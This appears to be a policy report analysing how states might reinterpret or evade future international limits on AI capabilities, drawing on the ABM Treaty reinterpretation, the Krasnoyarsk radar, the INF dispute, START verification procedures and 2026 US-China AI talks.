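# How states could reinterpret or evade future international limits on AI capabilities

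## What arms-control limits cover and how states narrow them

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they build, test or keep. The best-known agreements cover nuclear weapons. The United States signed eight such agreements between 1972 and 2010, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. Others cover chemical weapons, biological weapons and missile exports. In recent years researchers have drafted similar limits for artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks.

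A state that comes to dislike a treaty limit can keep claiming to comply while interpreting the text so that it doesn't cover what the state wants to do. In 1985, for example, the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed work on space-based defences that earlier administrations had thought it prohibited. Such a one-sided interpretation can be called scope-stretching. Limits on AI seem vulnerable to it because governments have not agreed on what terms like "AI system" and "autonomous" mean.

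### The parts of a limit

Most arms-control limits name a controlled item, forbid certain acts with it, set a threshold and grant exemptions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, did all four, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). It barred both sides from possessing, producing or flight-testing land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever their warheads. Missiles launched from ships or aircraft were exempt.

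Which act a limit forbids determines how early it applies and who can check compliance. A ban on deployment leaves a state free to build and test a weapon and wait to deploy it. A ban on flight tests applies earlier, and outsiders can check it because a missile in flight is hard to hide. A ban on development applies earlier still, but it covers laboratory work that almost no outsiders can see and that is hard to distinguish from research.

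Now take an invented rule for AI:

> No party shall develop, test or deploy an AI system that can attack computer networks for more than one hour without human direction, except to defend its own networks.

A government that wanted such a system could reinterpret every part of this sentence, starting with the item it limits. The government's lawyers might argue that software that secretly enters a foreign ministry's network and copies the files is spying, and that spying is not an "attack" because it damages nothing. Or they might argue that the software is not "an AI system" but thirty small programs that pass work to one another, none of which could attack anything alone.

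States can also narrow the acts that a limit covers, such as developing or testing a system. If a private company builds the system and the government buys it, the government can claim that it did not "develop" anything. If engineers run the system against a replica of a foreign network, the government can call that research and claim that only trials against real targets count as "tests".

States could evade the threshold by interpreting "human direction" generously. An officer who presses a key every 59 minutes would then count as directing the system, and the clock would restart each time. The exemption for network defense is the easiest provision to exploit. Breaking into an attacker's servers does help a state defend its own networks, and a government can describe nearly any offensive operation in those terms.

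Drafters who foresee these problems can instead limit something easier to measure than the capability itself, usually the amount of computation used to train a model. Such proxy limits also have gaps.

### Ways out of a limit

Scope-stretching is only one way out, and the alternatives leave different traces.

| What the state does | Under the invented rule | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope-stretching:** adopts a one-sided reading that puts its activity outside the limit | Declares that copying files is not an "attack" | Its legal opinions and official statements, set against the negotiating record and its own earlier statements |
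| **Designing around a limit:** builds something that stays outside the letter of a definition and keeps most of the restricted usefulness | Builds a system that pauses after 59 minutes for a keystroke | Technical specifications that sit just short of the threshold |
| **Concealed violation:** breaches the agreed meaning and hides the breach | Runs a ten-hour system at a secret site and denies that it exists | Satellite images, intercepted messages, inspections, insiders who talk |
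| **Open breach:** breaks the rule and does not pretend otherwise | Runs the system and announces that the rule no longer suits it | The state's own announcement |
| **Withdrawal:** uses the exit clause and ends its obligation | Gives notice, waits out the notice period, then builds | The notice, and before it any budgets or construction that make sense only without the limit |

Real cases can fit more than one category. The keystroke every 59 minutes is a design choice, but it works only if the state also claims that a keystroke is "direction", which is scope-stretching. States also change their defence after they are caught. When the United States spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in the early 1980s, Moscow responded in part by redefining the treaty phrase that governed where such radars could be located.

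The distinction between concealed violations and scope-stretching is still useful because it helps observers decide where to look. Observers worried about concealed violations need more sensors, while those worried about scope-stretching should read speeches, legal memoranda and budget requests, because a state that thinks it can defend an activity as lawful has much less reason to hide it.

### What monitoring can settle

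Monitoring means collecting facts about what a party is doing, and verification means judging from those facts whether it complies. Podvig and Woolf explain that in the American agreements with Moscow, the parties relied first on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and remote sensors, and later also on data exchanges and on-site inspections. Each government analysed the results and reached its own verdict. The treaties created standing consultative commissions where the two sides could raise complaints, hear explanations and sometimes agree on technical fixes. They created no independent organisation to collect data or rule on disputes.

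Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that the INF Treaty's verification measures gave high but imperfect confidence. The aim was to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it. Nitze based his endorsement partly on the clarity of the text. Clarity matters because inspectors can identify a violation only if they know what compliance requires, and many of the early disputes between Washington and Moscow grew out of vague treaty language.

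The dispute that ended the INF Treaty is a good test of how far facts alone can support a complaint. The treaty banned land-based cruise missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, but it let the parties test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from fixed launchers on land. The United States alleged that Russia had launched the 9M729 missile from a fixed launcher to distances beyond 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from the mobile launcher on which it later deployed it. Russia apparently replied that the long flights involved a different missile. If the American account is right, Russia used the exemption to conceal a violation.

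Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, so the United States had only its national technical means to monitor compliance. Podvig and Woolf think its evidence was, by all indications, convincing, but Washington showed it only to some NATO allies and never to Russia or the public. Washington raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia openly in 2014. The treaty's commission held its first formal meeting to exchange technical details in late 2016, and Washington did not name the missile until late 2017. The two governments therefore never agreed on a set of facts. Washington gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty lapsed that August. This was a weak penalty, because Russia had voiced reservations about the treaty before and may not have much wanted to keep it.

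Moscow's counter-charges, by contrast, were about the treaty's definitions. It complained that the United States used armed drones and had placed on land a type of launcher that ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said that neither violated the treaty. Nobody disputed that the drones and launchers existed. The two sides disagreed about whether an armed drone counts as a ground-launched cruise missile, and whether a launcher that could hold a banned missile counts as a launcher of banned missiles, so better satellite pictures would not have helped either side.

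### Who decides what the words mean

The main rules of international law for such disagreements are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States never ratified it but regards many of its provisions as binding as customary international law.

Under the general rule in Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. The government with the thirty small programs would have a weak argument under Article 31, because its reading of the invented rule may fit the dictionary definitions of the words but defeats the rule's evident purpose.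 The claim that spying is not an "attack" would be stronger, because states have long treated the two as different things.

The same article requires interpreters to consider the parties' later agreements about a treaty's meaning, as well as later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties". One state acting alone on its preferred reading does not meet that test. But if the others know about this and say nothing for years, the state can argue that their silence amounts to consent, which is why governments protest even when they expect no result. A reading that both sides adopt together is not evasion. The United States and Russia, for example, adjusted the START treaty's rules by consent when they agreed on special markings to accommodate a new Russian missile.

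Article 32 allows an interpreter to consult the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty as supplementary means of interpretation. The interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. A state that wants to stretch a text therefore has a motive to call it ambiguous and search the negotiating record for helpful remarks. Its opponents can do the same if they have access to the record.

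A state that reads a limit narrowly can appeal to the Lotus principle, which holds that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. The principle comes from a case about a 1926 collision on the high seas between a French steamer, the *Lotus*, and a Turkish vessel, in which eight Turkish nationals died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey needed a rule giving it jurisdiction, and Turkey answered that it needed only the absence of a rule against it. The Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey in 1927, on the casting vote of the Court's president, and wrote that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". Many lawyers think the Lotus principle is too broad. It also concerns conduct that no rule covers, so it does not justify reading an existing rule as narrowly as possible. A government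 whose conduct is at the edge of a definition can still use it to insist that critics prove the conduct is prohibited.

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. The United States gave notice in 1985 that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and neither China nor Russia has made such an acceptance. States could consent to the court's jurisdiction in an arms-control treaty, but they seldom do. In practice, each party interprets the treaty for itself, and the others can protest, take the matter to a commission, respond in kind or withdraw. Under these conditions, the Vienna rules do not stop a determined government, but they make it easier to recognise a poor argument, which can matter to allies and to the legislature that has to pay for the weapon.

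### International limits on AI in December 2026

No published agreement between states limits how capable an AI system may be. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, imposes duties concerning human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but excludes national defence. The two leading AI powers are holding talks, but their governments use different names for what they are discussing.

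The talks come out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for SI incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same sentences about a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) printed the two versions together.

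President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* reports that, according to the White House, he and Xi agreed to use the name for "applicable technologies". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it, but NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* notes that China has not confirmed this. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry stopped short of accepting the term, saying that it respects the American choice and that the parties can seek consensus as the technology develops.

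The difference between "SI" and "AI" is harmless in a dialogue, but in a limit it would help states evade their obligations. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical machine that far exceeds people in almost every field. A government bound by a rule on "SI" could later say that its targeting software, however capable, is not superintelligence, and a government that had only ever agreed to "AI" could say that it never accepted the other word. The United States and China had already agreed in May on a relationship of "strategic stability", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* discusses how their definitions of that term differ.

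The incident channel is similarly open to interpretation because the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it is unclear what kind of event would call for a message or what notice each side would owe the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", a term each government can interpret for itself. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

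The statement closest to an actual limit came after Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the rule as being that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The Straits Times reports the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

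VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Xi had used much the same words in September. The leaders were able to put a shared position in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "must never be fought", which is quoted in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

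An unwritten agreement can be legally binding. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties but does not affect the legal force of other agreements, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance its foreign minister had given Denmark. The minister had recorded his words in a minute, whereas for Shenzhen the public has only one participant's paraphrases on television, and their wording differs.

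The wording affects which decisions a limit covers. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. "Major military actions" might not, and "major military operation" almost certainly would not, since an operation can contain thousands of such choices. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that an officer switched the system on. The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced on 30 September according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, is compatible with the narrower versions but hard to reconcile with the broadest. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

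Checking compliance would be harder still. Satellite images can show a drone but not whether a person approved its target. Records of approvals might show this, but the state under suspicion would hold them. The AI clauses that the United States and China published in September provide for talks and an incident channel, but not for inspections or data exchange. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so an outside inspectorate seems unlikely for now.

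## The ABM Treaty: the American reinterpretation of 1985 and the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972, limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Its supporters reasoned that neither side would start a nuclear war if the other could retaliate. They thought an effective defence would weaken that restraint and push the other side to build more missiles. The treaty therefore kept defences very small, allowing each country two sites (one after 1974) with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at each.

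Both governments later tried to get around the treaty. The Reagan administration reinterpreted it in 1985. The Soviet Union built an enormous radar in a part of Siberia where the treaty did not allow early-warning radars, and claimed it was for tracking satellites.

### The text of 1972

The American dispute concerned two articles and a side agreement. Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* defines an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". The definition continues, after a comma, with the words "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, their launchers, and ABM radars. In Article V, each party undertakes not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. The ban does not cover fixed land-based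 systems. Article III limits where the parties may deploy fixed land-based systems, and Article IV allows the parties to develop and test them at agreed ranges.

The side agreement, Agreed Statement D, is one of seven statements that the heads of the two delegations initialled on the day of signing, published in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It covers future ABM systems "based on other physical principles", with components that could replace the missiles, launchers or radars. In 1972 people mostly had lasers in mind. To prevent any ABM deployment that Article III did not allow, the parties agreed that specific limits on these new systems would be subject to discussion in the treaty's consultative commission and to agreement under its amendment procedure. Statement D does not mention development or testing.

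This caused little trouble until March 1983, when President Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), covered lasers, particle beams and small rockets on orbiting platforms. Every serious version put some components in space. If a laser in orbit was an "ABM system", Article V prohibited the United States from even testing it.

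### How the broad reading worked

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, became the main defender of a reading that removed this obstacle. It runs as follows:

1. Under Article II, an ABM system is something that counters missiles *and* consists of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, since those were the parts such systems "currently" had.
2. A laser is none of these things, so a laser in orbit is not an "ABM system" and the ban in Article V does not apply to it.
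3. The only provision that does apply to lasers is Agreed Statement D.
4. Statement D restricts deployment alone. A party may therefore develop and test a laser in space, and needs the other side's agreement only when it wants to deploy one.

The practical difference between this and the traditional reading was narrower than the noise around it suggested.

| Activity | Broad reading | Traditional reading |
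|---|---|---|
| Testing a 1972-style interceptor system in orbit | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Testing a laser weapon in orbit | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Testing a fixed laser weapon at an agreed range on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying a laser weapon | Forbidden unless both sides agree | Forbidden unless both sides agree |

The argument depends mostly on the third step. If "ABM system" already included lasers, then Articles III and V already prohibited their deployment, and Statement D repeated the prohibition for no obvious reason. Lawyers try to avoid readings that make a provision redundant. *Weighing the Evidence* (Holmes and Weinrod, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, added that the drafters wrote "develop, test, or deploy" when they meant all three activities, but did not use that phrase in Statement D.

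At least one careful outsider, Irish (1986), accepted these arguments. In *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, he thought that the treaty's articles alone favoured the restrictive reading, because a permanent treaty meant to end an arms race could hardly ignore new technology, but Statement D changed his mind. He also considered whether the two delegations might have understood the treaty differently. In that case, he argued, each government was bound only by the minimum that both had accepted, which was to deploy nothing new without agreement.

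### The case for the traditional reading

Supporters of the traditional reading treat the list in Article II as a description of the equipment of 1972. They read the definition as functional, so that anything built to counter strategic missiles is an ABM system, whatever it is made of. This explains why the drafters included the word "currently", which would be pointless in a closed list. Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, also relied on the comma before "currently", which in English marks a phrase as adding information without narrowing what came before. She admitted that this may be a very fine point.

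Statement D is better evidence, and it counts against the side that relied on it. Its phrase "ABM systems based on other physical principles" would be close to a contradiction if an ABM system had to consist of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The delegations evidently used "ABM system" for systems with no 1972 hardware.

On the traditional reading, Statement D dealt with fixed land-based lasers. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of developing and testing them, which is one reason Article V does not cover them. Statement D made clear that neither side could deploy one without a further agreement. It still overlaps with Article III, but Raymond Garthoff, one of the American negotiators, argued that the treaty has other redundancies and that no rule forbids them.

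John Rhinelander, the delegation's legal adviser, made a more practical argument to Congress in 1985. In 1972 the Soviet Union was good at building existing types of missile defence in large numbers, while the United States was better at inventing new ones. On the broad reading, the Soviet Union had permanently given up what it was good at while leaving the United States free to develop and test new types. It is hard to see why Soviet negotiators would have accepted that.

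The text therefore favours the traditional reading, though Statement D is drafted badly enough for a competent lawyer to argue the other side.

### The negotiating record and the Senate hearings

In August 1971 the White House instructed the American delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing and deploying futuristic mobile systems. The delegates were to leave room for testing fixed ones on land without drawing attention to this loophole. Their draft of Article V covered "other devices" that could do the work of missiles, launchers and radars. The Soviet side offered a shorter text without that phrase. On 15 September Victor Karpov, the Soviet official handling the article, told the Americans that his wording made the phrase unnecessary. When they asked what his wording covered, he agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components". The Americans then dropped their phrase.

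This exchange is hard to reconcile with the broad reading. Defenders of that reading pointed out that Soviet delegates kept objecting to limits on future systems for the rest of that autumn. Irish inferred from Rhinelander's public testimony that Moscow had rejected the September understanding, which a working group had reached without firm instructions. Harbour answers that the two sides had by then settled the question of mobile systems and were arguing about fixed ones. She had more evidence than Irish, who wrote while the negotiating record was still secret. The administration released parts of it only in May 1987.

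The record also shows that Soviet negotiators feared a purely functional definition would cover their anti-aircraft missiles and radars. In December 1971 the Americans proposed the phrase "currently consisting of" to connect their functional definition with the Soviet list, and the Soviet objections quickly stopped. Sofaer stressed that the Soviet side agreed only after an American assured it that the talks would settle limits on future systems elsewhere. But that assurance fits either reading, since Article II only defines a term and the limits are in other articles.

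As the signing approached, Rhinelander wrote a memo on the meaning of each article. He noted that Article V banned any space-based or air-based device that could substitute for the listed components, and gave an airborne "killer" laser as an example. Paul Nitze, by then working for Reagan, was the only main American negotiator who later sided with the broad reading. The record has real gaps, partly because each delegation was trying to learn about the other's laser research while hiding its own.

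Both sides could quote the Senate hearings of 1972. Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked whether the treaty would affect a laser ABM system. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied that "development work, research, is not prohibited", and that deployment would require an amendment. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) quotes this exchange as proof that development was legal. But Gerard Smith did not say where the laser would be based, and his answer is also correct under the traditional reading if the laser was based on land.

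Witnesses who did distinguish fixed land-based systems from other kinds contradicted the later reinterpretation. The Army's acting chief of staff, General Bruce Palmer, told senators that the United States could look at futuristic systems "as long as they are fixed and land-based". De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, adds that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird described space-based lasers as prohibited. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. One of the two opponents, James Buckley, objected because it would stop the United States from developing a laser in space.

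Practice after 1972 also supports the view that the treaty banned testing of new space-based systems. From 1979 the executive branch sent Congress annual arms-control impact statements that treated such tests as forbidden, and the Reagan administration continued to do so until 1985. In April 1983 the Soviet general in charge of arms control, Nikolai Chervov, said that Article V banned defences based on lasers and other new principles. Senator Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, noted in 1987 that Sofaer had found no official American statement before October 1985 that expressly allowed the tests. This seriously weakens the claim that the treaty had permitted them since 1972.

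### Announcement and retreat

The broad reading came from the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. A White House policy group adopted it privately on 4 October 1985. Two days later Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the treaty permitted the testing and development of missile defences based on new physical concepts. The announcement surprised Secretary of State George Shultz, Congress and the NATO allies. Congress and the allies protested.

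At a meeting between Reagan and his advisers on 11 October, Shultz reportedly hinted that he might resign. On 14 October he announced that the new interpretation was "fully justified" but that the point was moot because SDI would keep to the restrictive one. Perle called this restraint temporary and, when asked, agreed that the Soviet Union could now test exotic weapons too. A few days later Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, called the American interpretation "deliberate deceit" in *Pravda*.

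No SDI project was due to leave the research stage before the early 1990s, so the timing of the reinterpretation seems odd. Irish found a likely explanation in a leaked letter from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. Reagan was about to meet Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva and was under pressure to promise that SDI would stay within research. Weinberger urged him to accept no limit based on the narrow reading. The Pentagon seems to have wanted the broad reading in place before anyone could reaffirm the narrow one at the summit.

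### How Congress held the line

Senators had reason to object to the reinterpretation whatever their views on laser weapons. Sofaer argued in part that the Senate had approved the treaty on a different understanding from the one the Soviet Union had accepted, and that only the latter was binding. If he was right, an administration could describe a treaty one way to the Senate and another way to its negotiating partner, then choose between the two versions years later.

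The Reagan administration wanted senators to accept the new interpretation without seeing the negotiating record, and for months it resisted releasing the record to them. Nunn and William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, led the effort to get it, and the Senate had it by November 1986, according to a comment piece in the Los Angeles Times (1986). In February 1987 Nunn warned Reagan that an abrupt change of interpretation "would provoke a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy* reports that Nunn published his own analysis of the ratification debate in March, and that Reagan agreed to postpone a decision while the State Department carried out another study. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then rejected the administration's claim in a 106-page report. According to the Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty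 reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing*, the committee warned that the dispute could affect how the Senate handled a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

Congress held the administration to the narrow reading by making clear that it would not pay for any test in fiscal years 1987 and 1988 that went beyond it. The administration kept the treaty out of the wording of the restriction, which spared it some embarrassment but had no practical effect. In May 1988 the Senate attached a condition to its approval of the INF Treaty that barred future presidents from reinterpreting that treaty in ways that contradicted what the administration's witnesses had told the Senate.

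According to Harbour, the Reagan administration never broke the narrow reading as it understood it. Complying was easier because it required giving up little. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that at least ten more years of research were needed to tell whether beam weapons could work as missile defences. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the reviewers, said that the narrow reading did not significantly restrain a sound programme. Congress might have found it harder to hold the administration to that reading if a working weapon had been ready to test.

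Holmes and Weinrod, who supported SDI, argued that the narrow reading of the treaty spoiled some of its experiments. A satellite could track objects in orbit but was not allowed to track a ballistic missile for an interceptor. An infrared telescope on a converted Boeing 767, meant to tell warheads from decoys, could not reach full performance. To work around the limits, the Pentagon kept power and sensor performance low, avoided aiming at anything on a ballistic path, and described devices such as the telescope as "adjuncts" or "subcomponents", words that do not appear in the treaty's ban on "components". The Federation of American Scientists thought the broad reading had no merit, but it regarded these workarounds as the real problem. It argued that many SDI tests involved components with ABM capabilities, and proposed replacing the disputed categories with performance thresholds.

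Some proponents stretched the broad reading further. Holmes and Weinrod claimed that small rockets that destroy a warhead by hitting it were also "based on other physical principles", because older interceptors used nuclear explosions and radar guidance. Harbour noted that a projectile hitting its target follows the same principle as a slingshot. The Heritage Foundation had gone further in its 1985 paper, arguing that Statement D required only discussion before a party deployed a new system. That ignores the second half of the clause, which requires agreement.

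In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading. It also ended the Defense and Space Talks with Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate Should Block the White House's End Run on the ABM Treaty* describes those talks as an attempt to clear the way for both sides to deploy missile defences cooperatively. When George W. Bush wanted a national missile defence, he gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required rather than trying to revive Sofaer's argument, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

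### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983 an American satellite photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a party's territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior can track incoming warheads and direct the interceptors that defend the country around it. Radars of this size also take years to build, so they would be among the first visible signs of a nationwide defence.

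The radar was about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east, away from that border, across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. It was plainly illegal as an early-warning station.

Moscow replied that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a space-tracking station. Agreed Statement F prohibits phased-array radars whose transmitted power multiplied by antenna area exceeds a set limit, but it exempts those used for "tracking objects in outer space" and does not restrict where these may stand. The Soviet defence therefore required only a false statement about the radar's purpose, not an unusual reading of the exemption. As Podvig and Woolf record, Moscow also tried to redefine the phrase about location, but it relied mainly on the claim about purpose. In this report's terms, the case was therefore closer to a concealed violation than to scope-stretching, although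 the radar itself stood in full view.

Before the Krasnoyarsk radar was switched on, analysts could infer from photographs that it was built for early warning. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, but its antenna is fixed to the face of the building, so the building's orientation determines which part of the sky the radar can watch. The Krasnoyarsk radar pointed low across the north-east, towards the path that missiles from American submarines in the North Pacific would take, and it filled a gap in the Soviet early-warning network. It also closely resembled a radar at Pechora, in the far north of European Russia, which Moscow acknowledged was for early warning. Its position and angle made little sense for tracking satellites.

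In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty. A year later it dropped the qualification, but the dispute lasted until 1989.

Nobody could overrule Moscow's account of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The two sides could exchange accusations in the consultative commission, but the treaty provided for no inspections that might have tested the Soviet account. A government could also argue that it had not yet deployed an unfinished radar, because Article II counts ABM components that are still "under construction", while Article VI only forbids a party to "deploy" early-warning radars outside the permitted locations.

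Moscow also tried to trade the radar for American concessions. It complained that the United States was modernising early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, both outside American territory. In 1985 it offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if Washington gave up those projects, but Washington refused. Work at Krasnoyarsk stopped in October 1987, a month after the Soviet government let American congressmen visit the site. Gorbachev then proposed turning it into an international centre for space research.

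The Reagan administration would not accept a conversion of the radar, and in 1988 it declared that it would conclude no new treaty on strategic arms until the radar was gone. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions. The following month he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the station was as big as an Egyptian pyramid and violated the treaty. He claimed that the leadership had needed four years to learn the full truth. This claim suited the leadership, but it may be partly true, because the Soviet military shared little with the diplomats who had to defend its projects. Former Soviet officials have said that the site was chosen to save money, because lawful sites farther north would have required building on permafrost.

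No Soviet legislator had demanded the documents or withheld funding, as Nunn had in the United States. The Soviet legislature heard about the violation after the government had decided to end it. The pressure came from abroad, and it worked once Gorbachev cared more about getting a new treaty than about keeping the radar.

In the meantime, the radar helped the case for the broad reading. Holmes and Weinrod listed Soviet violations among their reasons for adopting it. This is legally confused, because one side's breach may entitle the other to suspend a treaty but cannot change what Article II meant in 1972. The argument was still politically effective, since it allowed supporters of SDI to present strict compliance as something only Americans practised.

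### What an observer could have foreseen

In 1972 a careful reader of the published documents could have found the weak point on the American side. Lasers appeared to be covered by a separate provision that did not mention testing, and Buckley's vote showed that space lasers already had a supporter in the Senate. It was harder to predict which government would exploit the gap. Technological advantage was a better guide than negotiating positions, which would probably have led an observer to name Moscow, because the United States had asked for limits on new technology and the Soviet Union had resisted them.

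By the spring of 1983 it was much easier to predict that the United States would reinterpret the treaty. Reagan had announced a programme that conflicted with Article V. Amending the treaty required Soviet consent, and withdrawing would have meant abandoning the main arms-control agreement between the two countries. A new interpretation required neither. The Heritage Foundation published most of the argument for one in April 1985, six months before McFarlane announced it on television. An observer who read Washington policy papers would have been less surprised than Shultz was, but might still have got the outcome wrong. It depended on whether a few senators would read thousands of pages of old cables and whether their colleagues would then refuse to fund tests.

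The drafters of the 1972 treaty had foreseen the danger of a radar like the one at Krasnoyarsk, though not where it would be built. American negotiators had warned as early as 1970 that existing Soviet early-warning radars could track warheads and so had "significant ABM potential", and the treaty therefore restricted where such radars could be built. Anyone who compared this rule with Statement F could see that a government with a radar in the wrong place would call it a space-tracking station, because Statement F exempted such stations for their purpose, regardless of location. The photographs of 1983 made the violation close to certain, but they gave no indication of how long Moscow would deny it. Yuri Andropov was in power that summer, and few people would have predicted that a Soviet foreign minister would publicly admit the breach six years later.

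## The START treaties: procedures for new and disputed weapons

The two START treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons and were meant to settle in advance the kind of question that had prolonged the Krasnoyarsk dispute for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in July 1991, and it expired in December 2009. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, in April 2010.

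New START set three ceilings for each side: 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It lists every existing type by name and defines long-range land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers in terms that also cover their replacements, but it never defines "strategic offensive arms", the overall category it limits.

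### How the rules worked

The procedures tracked a new missile from the factory to its silo. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile left the factory, so that American satellites could watch it come out. From then on the treaty covered the missile, which carried a unique identifier that inspectors could check against a shared database. When a crew loaded it into a silo, it became "deployed", and Russia had five days to report the change.

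The treaty tied each of these stages to something an outsider could observe. A new silo counted once its builders first installed and closed the door, and a new bomber counted once its airframe left the building where it was assembled. These moments are somewhat arbitrary, but they make it hard to argue that an unfinished weapon doesn't count yet.

If the missile was a new type, its owner also had to hold an exhibition, at which the other side confirmed its technical characteristics and learned to recognise it. Each side updated the whole database every six months. According to a summary by the U.S. Defense Department, each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases for deployed weapons and eight at other sites such as storage and repair facilities. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted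 its warheads. The hosts couldn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false declaration risked being discovered.

The rules for counting warheads changed from treaty to treaty. The 1991 treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 let each government use its own method of deciding which warheads were "deployed", which came close to letting each set its own limit. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, even though bombers can carry many more. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared for the Senate, explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting the weapons actually on board would have given zero.

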